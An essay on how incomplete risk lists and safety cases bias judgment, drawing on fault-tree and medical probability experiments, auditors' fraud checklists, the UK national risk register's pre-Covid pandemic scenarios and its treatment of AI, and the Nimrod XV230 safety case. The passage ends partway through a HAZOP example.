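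*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that the way options were grouped changed how much money people allocated to each. The effect was weaker among people with relevant experience. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a recent replication of related work, supports the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

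However, a tendency towards equal shares cannot explain how the students answered when branches were missing in the car experiment. With four branches, an equal share is 25. Someone who started there and adjusted too little towards 46.8 would give an answer between the two, but the students answered 14. The other two groups also gave answers below 25.

### Why the missing causes disappear

There are at least three other explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, which psychologists call an availability effect. They may think of them but assign them to a remaining branch, for instance by counting bad spark plugs as an engine problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would be fairly sensible.

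Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, observed separately which causes people could think of, and had people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever the tree's designers could not make the causes or categories clear. Credibility explained none of the underestimate of missing causes, although people had definite ideas about what a credible tree looked like. If people had made the error because they trusted the tree, a company could have corrected it by telling staff that its list was provisional. The original instructions had already included a fairly plain warning to that effect, but it had little effect on people's estimates.

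Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some support, *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Breaking B into named parts usually increases its support, even though B still covers the same possibilities.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The patient was a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the three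 added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16% instead of 31%. In the theory's terms, when the three diseases were named, support for everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy rose from equal to the support for those two to about 2.2 times as much.

In a study by Redelmeier and colleagues, people overestimated the chance of a named outcome when the alternatives were left vague. The researchers asked medical students about a man who had had a heart attack. One group put his chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another put his chance of dying there at 21%. These add up to 99%, so being asked about an outcome wasn't enough to make either group noticeably overrate it. But when 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each judged one of four possible outcomes for the same patient, their average estimates added up to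 164%.

In another experiment, medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. For one group, the text mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses. For the other, it also listed four more serious conditions. Twenty per cent of the first group recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of the second. This decision is closer to professional review than any estimate about cars, but the evidence is thinner. If the 148 students were divided equally, the difference is about nine people, and by a standard two-sided test, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is roughly 9%. A student might also reasonably take the mention of a brain infection as a hint. That objection is weaker for the Tel Aviv physicians, who knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes.

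### Open and closed questions

Survey researchers have found much larger effects. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Some got an open question. Others got a list of four problems that people rarely mentioned unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. The interviewer told them they could name a different problem. About 2% of people who got the open question named one of the four, compared with 60% of those who got the list.

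Schuman and Scott found that an open question can also lead people to overlook an answer. They asked about the most important national or world event or change of the past half-century. Only about 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it when it was on a list. Many people probably took "event" to mean a war or an assassination, and thought of the computer only when they saw it. A reviewer given a blank page is therefore also likely to miss things, though not necessarily the same things as a reviewer given a form.

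### Auditors with fraud checklists

Financial auditors routinely use lists of warning signs, or red flags, to assess whether a client may be committing fraud. Karen Pincus tested one such questionnaire in 1989. According to Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, it made no significant difference when the case contained no fraud. When there was fraud, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it. Pincus suggested that unaided auditors may have concentrated on bad signs, while the questionnaire led its users to balance them against good and neutral ones.

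Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case that the American securities regulator had pursued. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and others had none. Separately, some had a standard audit programme, which lists the checks to carry out, and others designed their own. Those with the checklist again rated the risk lower than those without it. Those with the standard programme planned less effective checks, measured against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts, and were no more willing to consult fraud specialists.

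A higher risk rating made auditors want to call in a specialist but did not lead them to plan better checks. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore do harm mostly by making auditors less likely to call one in.

Wood's own experiment suggests how a list of red flags can reassure people. She gave 140 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms a case about a publisher of college textbooks. Some versions included irrelevant facts about the client. Which days a company gives its staff as paid holidays, for example, has no bearing on fraud. Earlier studies had found that irrelevant details lower auditors' estimates of risk, and in Wood's experiment this effect was stronger among auditors who had a list of red flags. She argues that the list serves as a description of a typical fraudulent company. Unlike heavy debt, an ordinary holiday schedule doesn't fit that description,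 so the auditor counts the schedule in the client's favour when it should make no difference.

The auditors in Wood's study averaged a little over three years' experience. She cites a study by Shelton in which irrelevant facts did not sway partners and experienced managers. Managers and partners normally review a senior auditor's assessment, so they probably catch some of these errors, at least if they go back to the evidence and don't just read the completed form.

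The choice of items on a list matters too. *Study IDs best 'red flags' auditors can use to spot financial fraud* (Shipman, 2024) reports an analysis by Joe Brazel and colleagues of the benchmarks auditors use to judge whether a company's figures look suspicious. The most common benchmarks were less effective at identifying fraud than less common ones, so a firm that based its checklist on usual practice would choose the weaker measures.

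In the doctoral thesis *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt made them explicitly connect red flags and odd figures to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. A checklist and this prompt both show auditors where to look, but the prompt also requires them to think of ways managers might be cheating.

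### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to ask people for causes that are not on the list. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo tested this on experienced hospitality managers, using a problem from their own trade. Like the students and mechanics, the managers put too little under "all other". Thinking up further causes reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

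Asking people for too many reasons why something might fail can backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task difficult and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that not much else could go wrong. Further experiments found this effect mainly among people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they had recalled. The knowledgeable people were also less biased to begin with, though they still adjusted too little. A company that wants its staff to name additional hazards would therefore do better to ask specialists, and to ask everyone else for two or three hazards instead of ten.

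In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and cited *Back to the Future* (1989) by Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Nancy Pennington. But Mitchell and her colleagues examined only how many reasons people gave and what kind, not whether the reasons were right. They also found that treating the outcome as certain mattered more than placing it in the past. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later asked people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did, which is useful if the plan is bad but doesn't show that they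 found its faults.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Their long list did this, and with it the Stanford doctors gave the two diagnoses on the short list 19 percentage points less probability in total. But a longer list can also distort judgment, because each risk described in detail draws attention away from those left vague. Lists of AI risks, which vary a good deal in what they include, have the same drawback.

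### From the laboratory to professional review

Most participants in these experiments worked alone, for a short time, on a problem that someone else had written. A working mechanic can inspect the car, and professional reviewers have colleagues, records and sometimes weeks. Some can also add a row to the form. The branches removed in the car experiments accounted for 39% and 53% of failures, more than a competent analyst is likely to forget. The errors in real reviews are probably smaller on average, although small omissions are no easier to notice than large ones.

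Professional analysts do leave out important causes. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the electrical cables for several safety systems were not kept apart. A single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each system independently fails once in 100 times, and a fire that disables all five has a chance of one in 10,000. Without the fire on the tree, the chance of losing all five calculated with an AND gate is one in ten billion, which is about a million times too low. Slovic and colleagues chose the case because something had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often experts make such omissions.

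The experiments are best at showing that an incomplete list can itself cause blind spots. Neither the students nor the Stanford doctors had a launch to protect or a product to sell, but changing the list still changed their answers, so incentives cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments did not vary what people stood to gain, so they could not show how much lists matter compared with incentives. The auditors came closest to working conditions, but they too were judging cases on paper, with no client to lose.

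## The British risk register: planning for the wrong pandemic

Before 2020, British officials planned for emergencies using a list of risks that had two entries for new infectious diseases in people. One was an influenza pandemic that would kill at least 750,000 people in the UK, and the other was an outbreak of another new disease that would kill about 200. Neither entry fitted Covid-19, a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. Unlike the students in the car experiment, the officials had years to notice the gap, expert committees to consult and the power to add an entry.

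### How the assessment worked

In *Module 1 report* (2024), Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains how the British government assessed national risks. From 2005, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, produced a national risk assessment. For each risk, the responsible department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning one that was bad but still plausible. Officials scored its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plotted the scores on a grid called a risk matrix. In 2014 and 2016, they left out any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. The full assessment was secret, but from 2008 the government published a shorter version, the National Risk Register.

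For an influenza pandemic, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which in 2019 meant 32.8 million ill and 820,000 dead. They based the likelihood on past pandemics. A 2019 assessment sheet released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists four influenza pandemics in about a century and puts the chance of another at 3–4% a year, or between 14% and 18% over five years. The same method would have given a coronavirus pandemic a likelihood of zero, because there had not been one.

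For other new diseases, the Department of Health used SARS as its model, a coronavirus disease that spread from Asia in 2002 and 2003. In a 2014 sheet, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials assumed 2,000 casualties and a death rate of up to 10%, or at most 200 deaths.

| Assumption | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| Deaths, 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
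| Deaths, 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties, 2019 | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of countermeasures, 2019 | Left out | Contact tracing controls the outbreak |

The last row matters most. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus, but in the other scenario they assumed that countermeasures would work. So nobody filling in these sheets had to consider how many influenza deaths the country could prevent, or what would happen if contact tracing failed against a new disease.

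The department's expert advisers had been more careful. In 2013, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens called another event like SARS "likely", but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The public version, the 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, left out this caution and said that a new disease might infect around 2,000 people and kill some 100.

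Officials also said in successive assessments that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, but the government did not produce one. Hallett is not satisfied that such a plan ever existed.

### From the scenario to plans and exercises

The Department of Health published its pandemic strategy in 2011 and had not updated it when Covid-19 arrived. Planners assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, while encouraging healthy people to carry on with normal life.

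Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that Britain's pandemic strategy was designed to deal with a disaster instead of preventing one. He thought that was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months, so he had a reason to blame the doctrine he inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He accepted that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but he thought it was sensible to have a plan in case they couldn't.

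The exercises followed the same division as the list. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for pandemic influenza. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants could not test whether they could have stopped the virus early. They concluded that Britain's plans were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

Eight months earlier, a smaller group had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The exercise was meant to explore a "large-scale" outbreak, but the scenario stopped at 50 confirmed cases. Participants asked for a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled MERS in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The department never assigned the work to anyone, and neither document was completed.

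Ministers also asked some of the right questions. In February 2017, a Cabinet sub-committee called for planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its April work plan included neither.

These episodes support the view that priorities and resources matter more than the wording of a risk register. The department suspended its research on quarantine in East Asia to reduce its workload. The readiness board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Work on influenza also fell behind, although influenza was at the top of the register. If officials had added an entry for a coronavirus pandemic, they might not have finished the work on that either.

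The missing entry probably did the most harm in areas where there was no planning at all. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. The government had to build both from scratch in 2020. Social care and staff absence were also weak points, but the readiness board had at least listed them.

### The Inquiry's findings and the defence

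Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She identifies five flaws in the risk assessments. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario and neglected prevention. They also assessed emergencies mostly one at a time, which left out the damage a response can do. A government board admitted in 2022 that earlier assessments had not covered measures such as lockdown, which contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Officials paid too little attention to people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health, and they did not connect the assessment to what laboratories, hospitals and other services could do.

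Hallett concedes to the officials that influenza was and still is the greatest danger, as experts across the Western world had advised. She also thinks it was rational to have both scenarios, and objects only that there were no others. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that governments cannot plan for everything and should build general capabilities they can adapt. She also argued that her unit lacked the staff to develop many pandemic scenarios.

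Some of the influenza work would be useful in any pandemic, including the plans for managing large numbers of deaths and the draft emergency legislation. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that it had been right to worry about influenza, but that influenza "proved an imperfect model for Covid-19". It is hard to say how imperfect the model was, because in 2020 the government abandoned the 2011 strategy instead of adapting it.

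Some witnesses and departments called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because coronaviruses had already caused outbreaks of SARS and MERS. Hindsight may make the warning signs look clearer than they were, but some warnings predate the pandemic. In 2003, Philip Mortimer, a leading British virologist, wrote that nobody should assume a further SARS outbreak "would be controllable". The World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS as urgent research priorities in 2017, and a year later added "Disease X", an unknown disease that might cause the next pandemic.

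South Korea and Taiwan contained Covid-19 quickly after learning from serious outbreaks of MERS and SARS respectively. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS. Direct experience may have changed those countries' preparations more than any form could have.

In its response, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario. It requires departments to consider several, but still uses the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general capabilities. By 2022, the pandemic scenario was no longer based on influenza or any particular route of transmission, according to that year's assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released. The Department of Health and Social Care is also working on separate response plans for diseases that spread through the air, through food, through blood or sex, by contact, and by carriers such as insects.

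The UK government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. Its pandemic entry, Disease X, still describes up to half the population falling ill. The register still lists smaller outbreaks of new diseases separately, but the pandemic could now be a coronavirus.

### What a risk matrix can hide

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate the chance of each scenario happening within five years and place it in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. They score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

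The table below applies these likelihood bands to four invented risks. It assumes that 101 to 1,000 deaths score 3 for impact and 1,001 to 10,000 score 4. Expected deaths are the chance multiplied by the number of deaths.

| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 110 | 4 | 3 | 6.6 |
| B | 24% | 900 | 4 | 3 | 216 |
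| C | 5.2% | 1,100 | 4 | 4 | 57 |
| D | 4.8% | 9,500 | 3 | 4 | 456 |

A and B are in the same cell, although B's expected deaths are about 33 times A's. C ranks above D, although D's expected deaths are eight times C's. The risk analyst Tony Cox described both problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance when likelier risks tend to be milder, as is common in national registers.

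On the 2026 matrix, Disease X is in the same cell as a failure of the water supply. Another cell holds seven risks, including outbreaks of new diseases, severe space weather, and cold and snow. These groupings are partly defensible, because the bands are wide to reflect that nobody can estimate most of these likelihoods precisely. A government may also reasonably consider more than expected deaths, and worry more about one huge disaster than about many small ones.

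The mistake before Covid-19 was to treat one scenario, in which an outbreak killed 200 people, as representative of all new diseases. The matrix itself was probably not at fault. Influenza deserved its place at the top, and the score for a new disease may well have been right for that scenario. But suppose that 19 out of 20 new-disease outbreaks kill 200 people and one kills 100,000. The average is then 5,190 deaths, 26 times the figure in the scenario, and scoring that scenario more precisely would not reveal this.

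The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method in 2021 and recommended setting priorities by impact and preparedness rather than likelihood. Hallett agrees that likelihood should count for less, because planners also need to think about unlikely events. In 2025, the UK government promised that by 2026 it would pilot an approach based on preparedness.

### AI as a long-term risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, Tech Monitor reported. According to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, that edition warned that AI could spread misinformation or make the British economy less competitive.

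The UK government now distinguishes acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic ones, which do their damage over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. Its main account of chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* published in July 2025, covers 26 of them. None has a score for likelihood or impact, because officials considered such scoring less effective for lasting problems that affect whole systems.

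The entry on AI focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, tampering with training data, fraud, images of child abuse, disinformation and job losses. A diagram connects AI to seven other risks, including cyber attacks and biological weapons. For the longer term, officials consider widespread unemployment and an arms race between countries. They do not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people cannot stop or correct.

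An MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say yes or no, but replied that the science department's own AI risk register already included such scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So part of the government has considered the risk, but the national register is the one written for businesses, voluntary groups and others who prepare for emergencies. Before 2020, different officials planned for pandemic influenza and for dangerous new diseases, and Hallett blames that separation for the gap between their plans that Covid-19 fell into. Keeping loss of control only on a departmental list could create a similar gap unless emergency planners also use that list.

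The 2026 register has 95 entries, including eight linked scenarios. New entries include cyber attacks on water and police systems and a mass IT outage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In the accompanying guide, the UK government mentions AI as a chronic risk and as a tool that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The guide's list of the most significant risks does not include any failure of an AI system.

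A single entry for a general technology like AI helps a bank's planners see that it affects fraud, cyber attacks and disinformation. Officials who update the assessment of an acute risk must also provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks make it worse. But an emergency planner needs to know how many people an event would affect, how quickly it would develop and who would have to respond. The AI entry has no scenario from which to work that out. Adding just one would risk repeating the mistake made with influenza, since preparations for an AI-assisted cyber attack would be of limited use if a widely used medical chatbot began giving dangerous advice.

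Spreading AI's effects across the other entries can also hide an increase in overall risk. Suppose AI doubles the chance of ten independent risks, from 2% to 4% each. All ten stay in the 1–5% band, so nothing moves on the matrix, although the chance that at least one happens rises from 18% to 34%.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* includes a partial remedy. The UK government advises organisations to hold workshops where they pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios that combine them. In its example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while companies cannot find enough skilled staff to defend themselves. Hallett found that pandemic exercises rarely included such "what if" questions. The hospitality managers who had to think of further causes recovered some of what their list had left out, and these workshops may do the same. However, the workshops are voluntary,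 and the instructions include no step for sending the scenarios to the officials who write the register.

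## The Nimrod safety case: assuming what had to be shown

British planners had no entry for a coronavirus pandemic, but the engineers who assessed the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, did list the fire hazard that later destroyed one, as H73. When they handed over their work in 2004, they had neither rated the hazard nor decided what to do about it. Their customer signed off the work anyway and later rated H73 as tolerable.

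### The fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Helmand province, Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another compartment. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that had no automatic extinguishers and that the crew could not reach. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

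Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for two years at the defence secretary's request and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no doubt that the fire started at a duct carrying hot air from the engines. His later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), gave the temperature of these pipes as 400 degrees. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it in about 1979 to feed an extra air-conditioning unit, and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

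The source of the fuel is less certain, because enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had probably overflowed through a tank valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped back in near the duct. He considered a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source. If the fuel did overflow, the valve and the duct were both working as designed, and no part of the aircraft had failed.

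### How the case was built

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

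The engineers had to identify hazards, judge how likely and severe each was, and record what controlled it. A fire in flight is catastrophic whatever starts it, so H73's rating depended almost entirely on likelihood and safeguards. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes what the compilers got wrong about both.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
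|---|---|
| Fire detectors and extinguishers protected the area | It had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 |

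The compilers also missed the overflow route, although crews had already seen fuel come out of the valve during refuelling.

The Nimrod safety case attributed its leak estimate to "in-service data", but it is hard to see how such data could have supported it. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 aircraft flying day and night for a year. The estimate may have applied to each coupling separately. Even then, if each aircraft had 500 couplings (an invented figure), 30 leaks would take about seven Nimrods flying nonstop for a year.

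At handover, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning without a risk rating. Hazard H73 was both. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team, which had not read them carefully, then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and put H73 in the "Tolerable" category. The percentages come from the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

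### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they thought that in writing the safety case they were recording something they already knew.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. If the true rate were one fire per 100,000 hours, the fleet would still have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of a clean record. Ruling out a rate of one fire per million hours with the same confidence would take three million hours without a fire.

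The Nimrod's record was also shorter than it looked. The duct, the extra air conditioning and the permanent refuelling equipment had flown together only since about 1989, 12 years before work on the safety case began. The RAF used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

Fuel leaks were a warning, but they had stopped causing alarm, much as damaged seals had on the shuttle. Another warning came in November 2004, four months before the compilers finished, when the air-conditioning part of the duct burst on a different Nimrod. The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected several errors in the table, but they had no part in the work and few knew it existed.

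All four errors made the aircraft look safer. Carelessness alone should produce some mistakes in the other direction, so the compilers probably accepted reassuring statements too easily. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because the investigators were looking for mistakes that had hidden the fire risk.

Money and workload mattered too. In the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes how the ministry's logistics branch had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. In 1998, a review team warned that the Nimrod force was short of people and experience, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team's leader had to deliver savings, support two wars and keep old aircraft flying because their replacement was late. Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures partly explain, but do not excuse,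 how little attention the safety case got.

Haddon-Cave found that, at the handover, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. This was concealment, which is worse than inattention. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised.

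H73 was already on the list of hazards and marked "Open", so a longer list would not have saved XV230. Someone needed to read the entry and treat that status as a reason to act.

### Why a safety case attracts favourable evidence

Under the ministry's definition, a safety case must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. An engineer who sets out to explain why an aircraft is safe has already accepted that it is. The engineer could instead ask "How could fuel reach the hot duct?" without assuming anything about the aircraft's safety.

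Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to read ambiguous evidence that way. Suppose an aircraft has 20 inspection records, of which 18 are reassuring if it is safe and 12 are reassuring if it is dangerous. An engineer who sets out to find ten reassuring records can find them in either case, so they don't help a reader tell whether the aircraft is safe. But if an outsider picks ten records at random, getting ten reassuring ones is about 660 times as likely with the safe aircraft as with the dangerous one, so the same ten records would then be strong evidence of safety.

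A reviewer therefore has to ask how the engineer chose the evidence. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Michael Power described something similar in *The Audit Society*. Haddon-Cave also warns that in the diagrams engineers use to set out these arguments, the top box usually contains the claim that the system is safe, and people fill in the boxes below to support it.

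### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". He proposed defining them as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He also recommended that the services write the documents themselves instead of paying contractors, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role.

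The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)* (Atherton, 2014), a presentation about the regulator that the ministry set up in response to the Review. The new name was one of the four the government rejected. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, which checked progress about two years later, the defence secretary's reasons were that a new name would add confusion and that people already understood "safety case" well. The panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter.

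The regulator's experience casts doubt on the defence secretary's second reason. The Military Aviation Authority writes in its manual, reissued in 2023, that people in military aviation had used the term "safety case" inconsistently and that its audits found safety cases poorly understood. The government had accepted the new definition for aviation, and the panel recorded that the regulations included it. Yet the manual still uses the old definition, and adds that a safety case will "prove that a system is safe".

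The name may not matter much, since medical students judged a heart patient's chances consistently whether they were asked about survival or death. Another reform, the safety statement Atherton describes, may have done more. A named senior officer must personally declare that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Without a valid statement, the aircraft stop flying, so a hazard marked "Open" becomes a problem for the officer who has to sign.

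### Do safety cases work?

Britain brought in safety cases for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, Americans debated whether to do the same. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a post to the System Safety mailing list, she summarised her argument that confirmation bias leads people to write incorrect safety cases and that reviewers have the same bias. Unless someone finds a way to counter it, she argued, judging each safety case separately will protect people less well than fixed rules based on past accidents.

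Peter Wilkinson replied to Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, in a review that the US Chemical Safety Board published. He had helped to develop the offshore safety regimes in Britain and Australia, so he was defending his own work, but he found a serious weakness in the paper. It claimed, without a source, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson said that North Sea figures did not support this. His figures cannot settle the matter either, because they start in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, and so do not show what accident rates were before.

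He agreed that confirmation bias was important, and said this was why Britain and Australia relied on a capable regulator to challenge every case. He also pointed out that fixed rules have a similar flaw, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. The Nimrod had a reviewer too, and Wilkinson would presumably say it was a poor one. That is fair, but it means a safety case is only as reliable as the people who check it. Leveson doubts that regulators can find enough people with the expertise to do this.

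Wilkinson's best evidence was a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Opinions were more mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and companies that have spent heavily on a safety case may overrate its value.

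Accident records are unlikely to settle soon whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years without effective safety cases, and that safety cases would halve this rate if they worked. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 37% if they don't work and 61% if they do. Such a record would be only about 1.6 times as likely if they worked, which makes it very weak evidence that they do.

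An engineer who answered Leveson on the same mailing list had found a safety case useful on a three-year rail project with 50 people, because staff came and went and it was easy to lose track of the remaining work. He agreed with her about confirmation bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

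In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases after a design is finished, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also note that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost, so the lack of evidence for safety cases is not a reason to single them out. AI developers who have begun to write safety cases still have reason to be cautious because of that lack of evidence.

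### HAZOP and STPA

Engineers have methods that make them ask how a system could become dangerous before anyone argues that it is safe. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1960s, a team states what should happen in each part of a design. It then uses a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than", to identify possible deviations, and asks what could cause each one and what would follow. A discussion of the Nimrod's duct and fuel system might have gone like this.

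| Guide word | Deviation | What the team would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Other than | Hot air flows at times other than engine start | Whether anything uses the duct in flight |
| More | A tank receives more fuel than it can hold | Where the overflow goes |
| As well as | The bay contains fuel as well as a hot duct | How fuel could get in, and who would notice |
| Less | The duct has less insulation than intended | How hot the exposed metal gets |

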